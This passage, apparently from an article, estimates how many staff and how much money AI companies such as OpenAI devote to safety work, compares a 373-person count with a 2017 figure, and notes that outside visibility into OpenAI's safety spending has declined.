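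The 373 people made up at most 3.4% of the four companies' employees. In mid-2017, Amodei counted two safety researchers among OpenAI's roughly 55 staff, or 3.6%. The two shares are probably similar by coincidence, because Amodei counted one small technical team, while Glass.ai looked for almost any work related to safety. The similarity is not evidence that the companies kept the same share of their staff on safety for nine years.

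Estimating spending from the new count still requires assuming a cost per person. At $300,000 each, 373 people would cost $112 million a year, and at $1 million each, $373 million. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to a new safety team can't substitute for a budget. The company promised the team 20% of its computing power but dissolved it within a year, Mint reports.

In some ways, outsiders had better information before 2020. Amodei and Daniel Ziegler mentioned the size of OpenAI's safety team in interviews, and until 2019 OpenAI's tax returns covered the whole organization. By 2024 the nonprofit's return showed spending of $7.8 million, less than in its first full year, because it no longer covered the company that did most of OpenAI's work.
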